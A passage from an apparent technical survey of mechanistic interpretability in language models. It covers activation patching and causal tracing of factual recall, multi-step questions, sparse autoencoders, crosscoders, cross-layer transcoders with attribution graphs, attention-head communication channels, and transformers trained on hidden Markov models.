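For example, if "basketball" leads by 4 logits in the clean run and trails by 2 in the corrupted run, the difference to restore is 6 logits.

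| State we restore | Lead of "basketball" after the patch | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the name, after layer 6 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Last token of the prompt, after layer 6 | −1.7 | 0.05 |
| Last token of the name, after layer 20 | −1.4 | 0.10 |
| Last token of the prompt, after layer 20 | 3.4 | 0.90 |

After layer 6, the information about the sport is at the name's position and has barely reached the last position of the prompt. By layer 20, replacing the state at the name no longer corrects the answer, because the last position already contains the information for "baseball".

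Copying clean states into a corrupted run tests whether a state is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying corrupted states into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can disagree. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination. If both words are corrupted, restoring the head's output does not restore the answer, because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron's output does, but only because the neuron received both words in the clean run. The head is therefore necessary but not sufficient. If two heads could each supply the answer alone, each would be sufficient but not necessary.

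The choice of prompts also limits what patching can find. The answer to both of our prompts is a sport, so patching cannot show where the model determines that the answer should be a sport. Similarly, Heimersheim and Nanda note that comparing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" traces information about the landmark, whereas comparing the first prompt with its Italian translation traces information about the language.

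### From a name to a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* used a version of this method, called causal tracing, on GPT-2 XL. The paper added random noise to the embeddings of a sentence's subject, such as "The Space Needle". Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one hidden state, at the subject's last token in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points.

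States near the end of the prompt also had a strong effect in the last layers, which was unsurprising because the model computes its prediction there. The effect at the subject was new. It came mainly from MLPs, whose outputs there restored up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The paper proposed that MLPs in the middle layers store facts and add them to the stream when the model processes the end of the subject's name.

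This location is less precise than it first seemed. Zhang and Nanda repeated the test with 145 pairs of prompts, replacing the subject with another real one instead of adding noise, and the peak in the middle MLPs almost disappeared. Across settings, noise produced a peak two to five times as high as replacement did, possibly because noise also disrupts the model's normal operation. In sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", some attention heads in GPT-2 small normally put 58% of their attention on "Mary". When the researchers added noise to the second "John", these heads put 26% on "Mary" and 21% on "John".

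The result also depends on how the effect is scored. With replaced subjects, Zhang and Nanda found that the effects at the subject's last token totalled 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. The original study had also restored several neighbouring MLPs at once. This gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring each MLP separately, so the result describes the combined effect of several layers.

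Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used a different intervention to trace how the fact reaches the end of the prompt. They blocked attention from the last position to chosen earlier positions over several consecutive layers of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive information about the question from the other words before it receives the answer from the subject.

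They also applied the logit lens to the hidden states at the subject's last token. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share fell by about 88% when they removed the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs at that position, and by less than 30% when they removed attention outputs instead.

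In 68% of the questions, at least one attention sublayer wrote a vector at the last position that decoded to the model's answer. In the subject's state, that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average. Attention therefore selects one of the subject's many attributes as it moves information to the last position. The ranking depends on the logit lens, which could place the answer too low if the subject's state represents it in a different form.

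Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind traced how Pythia 2.8B completes prompts such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", using 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players. They found that layers 0 and 1, the first two, combine the parts of the name at its last token. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 then add information about the athlete, including the sport. Several later attention heads, the most important in layer 16, carry the sport to the end of the prompt.

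To check this account, the team replaced parts of the model with simpler versions. They built a classifier from the weights of the head in layer 16 and the unembedding, and used it to read the sport from the state at the name. It was right for 98% of the athletes at layer 16 and about 90% at layer 6. When they gave the model only the name and removed all attention writes from layer 2 on, accuracy reached 94% with enough MLP layers, and 85% with MLP layers only up to layer 6. So the model looks up the sport even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. However, the team had selected athletes whose sport the model already predicted with more than 50% probability, so lookups for less familiar people may be less orderly.

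### More than one route to the same fact

Later studies support the general route, but not fixed roles for attention and the MLPs. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found that in Qwen-based models, attention in the earliest layers contributes more to factual recall than the MLPs do. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found both of the original sites in all four models it tested, with MLPs contributing most at the early site. Early attention also contributed in Qwen and in Dream, a model initialised from Qwen. The two papers disagree about which sublayer matters more in Qwen, but both found that early attention contributes more than the original account suggested.

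A fact also doesn't seem to come from one layer. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a name for the model to answer correctly. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they might send the state at the name from the embedding straight to layer 4 and then to layer 8. In the layers between, they insert states from a prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need those layers to process Merkel's name.

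In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them. Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers, which was longer and deeper in the model. These alternatives show what the layers can do when researchers change their inputs, which may differ from what they do in a normal run. But they suggest why editing a fact in one layer can succeed even if the fact isn't stored there. Hochman and colleagues think the edit may change one necessary step in a longer calculation.

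The last position can also combine information from several sources. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) reports that factual recall adds up the contributions of several independent mechanisms. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) gives a clear example with prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" and "In 2020, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", whose answers are Real Madrid and Juventus.

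In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they copied the state at the end of the subject's name from the prompt for one year into the prompt for the other. In our example, copying the 2010 state into the 2020 prompt would raise the logit of Real Madrid, lower that of Juventus, and barely change those of the player's other clubs. Adding a general "2010" direction, estimated from other subjects, had at most about a quarter of the effect. The state at the name evidently contains information specific to this player in this year, beyond the player's identity and a date.

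Patching the name is enough to shift the prediction, but the year also affects the answer by a route that bypasses the name. When Niwa and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to the year, the right answer also became less likely. This effect began in the middle layers, later than the effect of blocking attention from the name to the year. Both routes contributed to the answer for most questions, in proportions that varied by question.

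### Two-step questions

A question like "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is" requires a model to identify John Lennon and then recall Yoko Ono. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied such questions in six Llama and Pythia models in *Hopping Too Late*. They excluded questions that a model could still answer with part of the wording removed, as in "The spouse of *Imagine* is".

To find out what a state contained, researchers inserted it into a different prompt that asked the model to name and describe an entity. In 41–78% of cases, the model named the question's intermediate answer, such as John Lennon for the state at "Imagine". When Llama 3 8B went on to answer the question correctly, the intermediate answer could first be read from the state at around layer 9 of 32. The final answer first appeared in the state at the end of the prompt, at around layer 14.

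The order fits two lookups in sequence, but the first figure is probably too early because the model can continue processing a state after the researchers insert it into the new prompt. If the state contains only "performer of *Imagine*", the remaining layers may look up John Lennon during the test.

Tirosh and colleagues cite this work as evidence that a model can finish the first step too late. Biran and colleagues suspected that the remaining layers might lack the knowledge needed for the second step. To test this, they copied a state from a late layer into an earlier layer at the same position, which they call back-patching. For example, they might copy the state after layer 20 into layer 8 and run layers 9 to 32 again. On questions that a model had answered wrongly, although it gave both facts correctly when asked for them separately, back-patching produced the right answer in 32% to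 66% of cases, depending on the model and position.

In these percentages, a question counts as fixed if any pair of layers works, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs. If each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by luck, at least one would succeed for 39% of questions. Real pairs are far from independent, so luck would fix fewer questions than this, but measuring how many would require a comparison with equally many irrelevant patches.

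The pattern of successes is more convincing than the percentages. At the last position in Llama 2 13B, back-patching worked best when it moved a state from the upper layers to the lower ones, as we would expect if the model needed more layers to finish. But when models got the answer wrong, the first step came later on average in only four of the six models, and the delay was large only in Llama 3 8B, where it was three layers. Running out of layers probably explains some failures, but not all.

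The states at "Imagine" show only that the intermediate answer is available. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives more direct evidence that a model can use such an answer.

### Longer chains of relationships

Csordás and colleagues found that models did not use deeper layers for questions with more steps. But Curth and colleagues found limited signs that the number of steps mattered in their family stories, which they tested on GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama models with about 120 million to 14 billion parameters.

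The patching experiment changed one relationship in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", and then restored the original hidden state at one position. Restoring the state at the changed word stopped recovering the original answer once later positions contained information about the new relationship. Restoring the state at the end of the prompt began to work at the layers where that information had arrived there. In longer stories, both transitions happened in earlier layers on average.

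The studies differ in most respects that could matter:

| | Csordás and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | Curth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Competition math and factual questions with several steps | Common-sense questions, school math and competition math | Family stories with 2 to 10 relationships |
| Part of the answer measured | Average over all tokens | Average over all tokens | A single token |
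| Measure of depth | Average layer number, weighted by the effect of skipping each layer | Depth at which writes and lens readings change character | When the answer becomes readable and when information reaches the last position |

The choice of models is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because Csordás and colleagues also examined Llama 3.1 8B, in which Curth and colleagues saw easier answers appear earlier. Averaging over tokens is a better explanation. If 5 tokens in a 100-token answer need a difficult step and rely on layers that are 6 deeper on average, the average for the whole answer moves by only 0.3 layers, which would be hard to detect with 20 examples per difficulty level. Curth and colleagues could detect a smaller change because they tested 100 stories of each length with the logit lens and up to 30 with patching, all with one-word answers.

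But in their test, every extra relationship also makes the story longer, so the model may be responding to length rather than difficulty. The original stories in the main patching experiment also contained only brothers and sisters, and adding another sibling usually doesn't change the answer. In longer stories with more varied relationships, information still left the changed word earlier, but it no longer reached the last position earlier. The results are therefore compatible with the other two studies. Pretrained models may shift the point where they combine information by a few layers, but there is little evidence that they use a large reserve of late layers for harder questions.

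Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task, using 1,000 stories. When they updated all the weights, correct answers to harder stories appeared in later layers, and the models used much more of their depth to combine relationships. But these models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. When they trained only small additions to the attention weights, the models kept their language ability and handled longer stories. The answers in these models became readable at about the same depth for short and long stories, although patching showed that the models still spread the work over more layers for longer stories. The need to predict ordinary text may therefore limit how freely a model can use its layers for one task.

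The fine-tuned models also show why a failed patch can be misleading. Restoring "brother" in a story where it had been changed to "uncle" worked much less well than the reverse. Repairing the state at the original word was not enough because later positions already contained information about "uncle".

### A readable answer that loses

Even if the right answer appears in an intermediate state, the model may not output it. For the longest family stories, the logit lens reached 50% accuracy in the middle of Phi-4-Reasoning, but the model's final accuracy was only 10%. It often predicted a blank line to fill in instead, perhaps because the prompt was not in the format it was trained on.

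Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, argue that something similar happens when models count letters. They gave prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" to Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and most models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1, while Llama's answers were spread almost evenly.

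Linear classifiers could still recover the count from the state at the word's last token more than 80% of the time in most layers, even when the model's answer was wrong. At the end of the prompt in Qwen2.5-3B, their accuracy was always below 80%, so some information seems to get lost between the two positions. Datta and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each letter, so high accuracy at the word shows that its state contains information about spelling, but not that the model has counted the letter in the question.

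Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens to follow the gap between the probability of the model's wrong answer and that of the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLP in the second-to-last layer widened the gap by about 4 percentage points. The last layer's attention added about 9 points and its MLP about 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, nearly all of the effect came from the last MLP, which added about 7.5 points. Larger and instruction-tuned models showed a similar pattern. They conclude that the last layers suppress the right answer.

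The gap alone can't establish this, because it also grows when both answers gain probability and the wrong one gains more. Suppose the lens gives "1" and "3" a probability of 5% each before the last layer, and 50% and 20% after it. The gap grows from zero to 30 points, although the probability of the correct answer, "3", has quadrupled. Selecting only prompts that the model gets wrong makes a growing gap more likely, because the wrong answer has to be ahead at the end.

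Patching provides more direct evidence of suppression. In Qwen2.5-3B, restoring the clean output of one attention head in the last layer gave a score of about −0.10 to −0.15, so the head's normal output worked against the right answer. But the model already favoured the right answer on every clean prompt that Datta and colleagues used, so the head might lower the model's confidence in general, including when it is right. Removing the head's output on prompts that the model gets wrong would show whether it causes those errors.

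## Following features and the layers that read them

Copying a hidden state from one run into another can show that an answer depends on that state, but not which part of the state matters, because the copy includes all of it. To separate the parts, researchers usually use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few feature directions. Once these features are labeled, we can follow one through the layers and look for the components that respond to it.

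### How a sparse autoencoder takes a state apart

The encoder turns a state $h$ into a code $f$, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximate state:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The code is much longer than the state. One set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small has 24,576 features per layer, 32 times the width of the stream. The nonlinear function $\sigma$ sets nearly all of them to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of $f$ is its strength. In the standard design, training minimises

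$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

so the autoencoder has to rebuild the state accurately while paying $\lambda$ for each unit of feature strength. Other designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ strongest features.

Suppose the stream has two dimensions and the autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the state (3, 4) exactly from 3 units of the first direction and 4 of the second, or from 5 units of the third alone. The penalty is 7$\lambda$ for the first two directions together and 5$\lambda$ for the third, so training favours the third. Superposition makes such choices unavoidable, because a model with more features than dimensions can write the same state in many ways. We can therefore trust the decomposition only if the model combines few features at a time.

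The rebuilt state is also only approximate. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, report that their autoencoders left 8–11% of the variance unexplained in Pythia models, 21% in Gemma 2 2B and 30% in Llama 3.2 3B. When they ran the models on rebuilt states, the next-token loss rose by 0.40–0.57 in the Pythia models, 1.48 in Gemma and 0.35 in Llama. Llama had the most unexplained variance but the smallest increase in loss, so unexplained variance is a poor guide to how much information the model uses is missing from the rebuilt state.

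### When two features count as the same

Researchers usually train a separate autoencoder for each layer. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models (2025)* notes that this takes a lot of compute and often yields redundant features. Separate training also makes it hard to study whether a feature persists across layers, because each autoencoder numbers its features arbitrarily and chance in training affects which features it finds. Feature 500 at layer 5 therefore has no particular connection to feature 500 at layer 6.

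One remedy is to train a single autoencoder on the states of all layers, as Lawson and colleagues did, so that a feature has the same direction in every layer. Another is to keep the separate autoencoders and match their features afterwards. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) and *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) do this by comparing the features' weights, while *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) compares when the features are active. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, which computes a single code from all layers and reconstructs each layer from it.

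These methods can disagree about the same feature. For example, a "French" feature might be active on exactly the same texts at layers 5 and 6, but its direction might turn by 60 degrees between them. Or its direction might stay the same, but the feature might be active on only half of the texts at layer 6.

| Method | Same texts, direction turned by 60 degrees | Same direction, half of the texts |
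|---|---|---|
| One autoencoder for all layers | Two features | One feature, active less often at layer 6 |
| Matching by direction | Two features | One feature |
| Matching by activity | One feature | Two features |
| Crosscoder | One feature that changes direction | Probably two features |

### How long features last

Lawson and colleagues found that a feature in the Pythia models was usually active at only one layer for any given token, although most features were active at several layers across 10 million tokens. They had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on.

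They measured this with the variance of the layer at which a feature is active. If a feature is active only at layer 4 on one token and only at layer 10 on another, the variance is 0 for each token but 9 for the two together. In the Pythia models, the variance within a token was only about 1–10% of a feature's variance over all tokens. Evidently the same feature can be active at many different layers depending on the token, but it rarely stays active across many layers on a single token.

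This doesn't necessarily mean that later layers remove the feature. If its direction drifts, another feature in the dictionary may activate in its place. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for drift with the tuned lens's translators, but this made features only modestly more persistent. A feature may also drop out because the autoencoder kept only the 32 strongest features of each state, after scaling all states to a standard size. If states grow by 4.5% per layer, as in GPT-2 XL, an unaltered write would lose just over a third of its relative strength in ten layers and might no longer be among the top 32.

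Balagansky and colleagues found that features persisted more in the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B. They paired each feature at one layer with exactly one at another so that the paired weights differed as little as possible. They then used a language model to assess whether the paired features' descriptions meant the same thing. Almost no pairs had matching descriptions in the first layers, but the share that did rose after layer 10. Features from layers 10, 12 and 20 stayed similar to their matches for about five layers.

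The autoencoders caused part of the early turnover. The one for layer 2 used 141 features per state on average, and the one for layer 3 used only 59, which left many features without a natural match. When Balagansky and colleagues chose autoencoders with more similar sparsity, the matched features predicted the next state much better.

They also skipped single layers by relabelling the features of one layer as their partners in the next. This did little damage beyond layer 10. But rebuilding the earlier state with its own autoencoder and passing it on worked at least as well, so the test is stronger evidence that neighbouring states are similar than that the matching is correct.

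One-to-one matching gives every feature a partner, even a new one. Laptev and colleagues dropped this requirement and looked for each feature's most similar predecessor in three places: the previous state, the attention write and the MLP write. If only the predecessor in the previous state is active, the layer probably inherited the feature. If only a predecessor in a write is active, the feature is probably new. If predecessors in both the previous state and a write are active, the layer probably modified an existing feature.

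In Gemma 2 2B, many features in the first six layers had no active predecessor. The middle layers were fairly stable. From around layer 16, inherited features became more common, and after layer 18 fewer new ones came from the MLPs. Laptev and colleagues then removed predecessors to see whether the later feature switched off. Removing the most similar predecessor worked much better than removing one chosen at random from the five most similar, so similarity in direction is some evidence of a causal link.

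Balcells and colleagues found nearly the opposite trend in GPT-2 small. They counted a feature as passed on if its activity correlated at 0.95 or higher with that of a feature in the next layer. One feature for "panic" passed this test from layer 0 to layer 5. But more than half of all features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and about 80% did in later layers.

The models and definitions differ. With a threshold of 0.95, a feature whose best match has a correlation of 0.94 counts as one disappearance and one appearance. Balcells and colleagues also looked for the vanished features in the part of the next state that the autoencoder failed to rebuild, and saw no sign of them there. They suggest that features may have split or merged instead. For example, one feature in layer 2 responded to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related one in layer 4 responded mainly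 to evidence in court.

Such a change could reflect the model's computation or just the autoencoder's dictionary of features. Larger autoencoders often divide a broad feature into several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. All the autoencoders in this study had the same number of features, which rules out dictionary size as the cause, but two dictionaries of equal size can still divide the same information differently.

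There is also direct evidence that matching features by direction misses many causal links. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, looked for triples in which a feature in the stream and a feature in the next MLP's output jointly predict a feature in the resulting state. They tested 262,735 triples in Pythia 160M by removing the MLP feature. The target feature changed by at least two of its standard deviations in 38,125 of them, and in 88% of those, neither source feature had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the target.

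Strong effects were still more common when similarity was high. When the MLP feature's similarity to the target was at least 0.7, 70% of triples had strong effects, compared with 14.5% overall. The links found by direction matching are therefore often real, but the method misses most real links. The result was weaker in Gemma 3 4B, where 54% of strong cases fell below the threshold, and Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples in that model.

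### Crosscoders and changing directions

Per-layer autoencoders also make simple computations look complicated. Suppose features 1 and 2 are present from layer 10 to layer 14 and combine to produce feature 3, which is present from layer 12 on. Separate autoencoders would list 13 features: five copies each of features 1 and 2, and three of feature 3. A crosscoder could ideally describe the same thing with three. It computes

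$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W^l_{\text{enc}}h^l + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat h^l = W^l_{\text{dec}}f + b^l_{\text{dec}}$$

so a feature has one strength per token but a separate direction for each layer. The length of its direction vector at a layer shows how strongly the feature contributes there. The training penalty adds up these lengths over all layers, which discourages the crosscoder from listing a feature at layers where it isn't needed.

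Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues trained one on an 18-layer model. In a random sample of 50 features, most peaked at a particular layer and were weaker before and after it. Some faded suddenly, others gradually, and many were still substantial at most or all layers. Their directions were much more stable than chance would predict, but they drifted considerably even where the features remained strong. This drift suggests that the stream doesn't just carry these features passively.

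The MLPs may cause some of the drift. A second crosscoder compared the stream before an MLP with what the MLP added. Its features fell into three clear groups: those only in the stream, those only in the MLP's output, and those in both. One feature found only in the MLP's output responded to words about uniqueness, and its inputs were features for particular words such as "special" and "exceptional". The shared features had only weakly similar directions in the two places, as if the MLP were writing them back in a different direction.

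For a given number of features, the crosscoder described the model better than separate autoencoders did, which is good evidence that the layers share structure. However, it needed about twice as much training compute to reach the same loss. Its design also keeps a feature's relative strength at each layer the same for every token, so a single feature cannot be active at layer 4 on one token and layer 10 on another. Lawson and colleagues observed this kind of shift with their shared autoencoder.

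### Replacing the MLPs with features

Knowing how long a feature lasts doesn't tell us what produces it or what it does. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Circuit Tracing* with a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder imitates a computation instead of describing a state: it predicts an MLP's write from the MLP's input. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP writes at that layer and all later ones:

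$$f^l = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^l_{\text{enc}}h^l), \qquad \hat m^l = \sum_{k \le l} W^{k\to l}_{\text{dec}} f^k$$

JumpReLU leaves values above a learned threshold unchanged and sets all others to zero. A feature that several MLPs would have to keep renewing in the original model can therefore be a single feature here.

Using these predictions in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer model, the replacement built from the largest transcoder matched the original's top token on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens didn't inflate the result. With this much disagreement, the replacement isn't enough by itself to explain the original.

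For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP write and the predicted one. They also freeze the attention weights and the denominators of the normalisations. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original by construction, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work the same way.

The benefit is that features now affect one another linearly. The contribution of feature $s$ to the input of feature $t$ is

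$$A_{s\to t} = f_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $w_{s\to t}$ is a virtual weight that includes every route through the residual connections and the frozen attention. If a "Texas" feature has strength 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 2. If another feature contributes 1.5 and an error term 0.5, the total input to "say Austin" is 4. An attribution graph shows all such contributions for one prompt, from the input tokens to the output logits. The full graph can have millions of connections. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes while reducing the explained behavior by 20%.

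Like path expansion, the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to particular positions. Error terms also have no inputs in the graph, so if most of a feature's input comes from them, most of that input can't be traced further back.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model from Anthropic, using a transcoder with 30 million features. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It might look up Texas and then its capital, or it might have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

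The graph contained evidence of both an indirect route and a more direct one from Dallas to Austin. In the indirect route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for "capital" activated others that promote saying the name of a capital. The Texas and capital features together activated "say Austin" features.

The researchers chose labels for the features before testing this account in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital led the model to give an answer that wasn't a capital.

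They then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California features taken from the same prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", which is hard to explain if it only used a memorised link from Dallas to Austin. This resembles swapping "spider" for "ant" in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Replacing Texas with a place that isn't a US state sometimes required a stronger change.

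The tests have two weaknesses. To suppress a feature, the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its normal strength, which goes further than removing it and may produce states the model never normally reaches. They also held features at fixed values up to a chosen layer, which guaranteed agreement with the graph's direct effects before that layer. They rightly put most weight on changes in the model's answer.

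In a longer example, the model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". When researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green", the final word's probability changed only if they intervened at the line break. A hidden state can therefore influence a word many positions later, though features for planned words appeared in only about half of the poems.

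Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these cover only a small fraction of what the model does. A more basic objection is that the transcoder may reach the same result as the original model by different steps. For example, it could write a feature from layer 3 directly to layer 12, when in the original model each MLP in between builds on the last. Ameisen and colleagues accept this risk and check for it with interventions. The effects were generally consistent with the graphs, with some deviations. The swaps are good evidence that the Texas features influence the answer, but they don't confirm every arrow in the graph.

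### How a later layer picks up an earlier write

A feature affects later layers only if their weights respond to its direction. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (*Talking Heads*, 2024) studied how this works between attention heads in GPT-2 small. They used the kind of sentence that Zhang and Nanda had tested, in which John and Mary go somewhere, John gives something to someone, and the model has to predict "Mary" as the recipient. Earlier research had identified "mover" heads, which copy a name to the output, and "inhibition" heads in earlier layers, which stop the mover heads from attending to the repeated name.

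A head's reading and writing matrices can carry up to 64 independent signals. Merullo and colleagues therefore split each matrix into 64 parts, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. They scored how well the output of each part fits what a later head reads:

$$\frac{\|W_1W_2\|}{\|W_1\|\,\|W_2\|}$$

If a part writes along (0, 1), the score is 1 when the later head reads only that direction and 0 when it reads only (1, 0). The scores for whole heads were too noisy to reveal known connections, but among the separate parts, one or two usually stood out. In one inhibition head, the best part scored five standard deviations above the average.

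Removing the best part of an inhibition head generally weakened the mover head's preference for "Mary" by 7–14%, but had little effect for one of the four heads. The signal also encoded position. Moving along the one-dimensional channel in one direction suppressed whichever name came first, and moving in the other direction suppressed whichever came second. Swapping the signals between two prompts removed an average of 97.5% of the model's preference for the correct name, but reversed the preference in only 35% of cases.

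The model read a list of items, then the same list with one missing, and had to name the missing item. Merullo and colleagues varied the signals from three inhibition heads together and found a separate region for each list position. With nine or ten items, the regions became small and fragmented, so the channel seemed to lack capacity for longer lists. Setting the signals to a suitable region raised accuracy on three-item lists from 64% to 86%. The researchers used the position of the right answer to choose the region, so the result shows that the channel controls which item the model names, but not that the model could have reached this accuracy unaided.

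The method found no comparable channel for signals that affect attention keys, and it can't cleanly calculate scores for queries or keys in models that encode position by rotation, such as gpt-oss.

Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, describe autoencoder features by what activates them and what later layers do with them. Whereas the logit lens would apply the unembedding directly to a feature's direction $v$, Query Lens includes the later attention and MLP sublayers through their slopes on a particular text:

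$$\text{token scores} = W_U\Big[\prod_{k>l}(I+J_M^k)(I+J_A^k)\Big]v$$

$J_A^k$ and $J_M^k$ are the slopes of the attention and MLP outputs at layer $k$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Unlike the Jacobian lens, Query Lens doesn't average over many texts. A second version works backwards from a feature's encoder vector to find the input tokens that would activate the feature.

Each method listed 25 tokens for a feature. Lee and colleagues checked how many of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature were on the list. They also strengthened the feature and checked how many of the 25 tokens it then promoted most were on the list. The table gives the better of two versions of each lens.

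| Model | Activating tokens: logit lens | Activating tokens: Query Lens | Promoted tokens: logit lens | Promoted tokens: Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12% | 39% | 13% | 15% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 2% | 22% | 6% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2% | 14% | 8% | 9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4% | 22% | 8% | 9% |

Query Lens is much better at finding what activates a feature, but in the two largest models it is only slightly better at finding the tokens a feature promotes. Even the best lists missed about 85–90% of those tokens. Some of this gap is unsurprising, because a slope describes the effect of a tiny change, while strengthening a feature is a large change.

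Lee and colleagues also propose that each layer reads features through its own low-dimensional channel. They fitted rank-64 maps from GPT-2 small's features to the responses of later layers, and found that maps to the same later layer overlapped much more than maps to different layers. However, the printed formulas compare the maps' column spaces, which contain the directions in which a layer responds, rather than their row spaces, which contain the directions it reads. The result may therefore show only that each layer writes in characteristic directions. The overlap alone also doesn't show that the real channels are as narrow as 64 dimensions, because Lee and colleagues imposed that limit.

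*Anthropic's Circuits Updates (2026)* includes a preliminary test of whether a feature's downstream connections reveal what it does. Two features responded to the word "green" and promoted similar tokens. When a model was asked for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature connected mainly to features for writing colour codes, and suppressing it changed the answer when the question was about the hex code for green.

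The researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar features, where only one feature in each group affected the answer to a given prompt, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the candidates. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and guessing would give 0.5. With only the texts that activated each feature most, the score was 0.457. Adding the tokens each feature directly promotes improved it to 0.446, adding its downstream features instead improved it to 0.381, and adding both improved it to 0.355. With only ten groups, however, moving the right feature from last place to first in one group changes the average by about 0.1, which is more than the gain from adding the downstream features.

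## Models trained with a different residual path

Most of the experiments so far used models that were already trained. They can show, for example, that late layers matter less than early ones, but not whether this comes from predicting text or from how these models add and normalise what each layer writes to the residual stream. To separate these causes, researchers have to train new models and control either the text or the residual path.

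### When the right internal state is known

For ordinary text, nobody knows exactly what a transformer's hidden state should contain. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by training small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a token with each move. One example in the paper has three states, A, B and C. It emits 0 when it moves from A to B, 1 when it moves from B to C, and a random 0 or 1 when it returns from C to A.

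An observer who knows these rules but can't see the current state has to give each state a probability. These probabilities make up the belief state. If $\eta$ is a row vector of the probabilities, the observer updates it after seeing token $x$ with Bayes' rule:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

Entry $(i,j)$ of $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that the process, when in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

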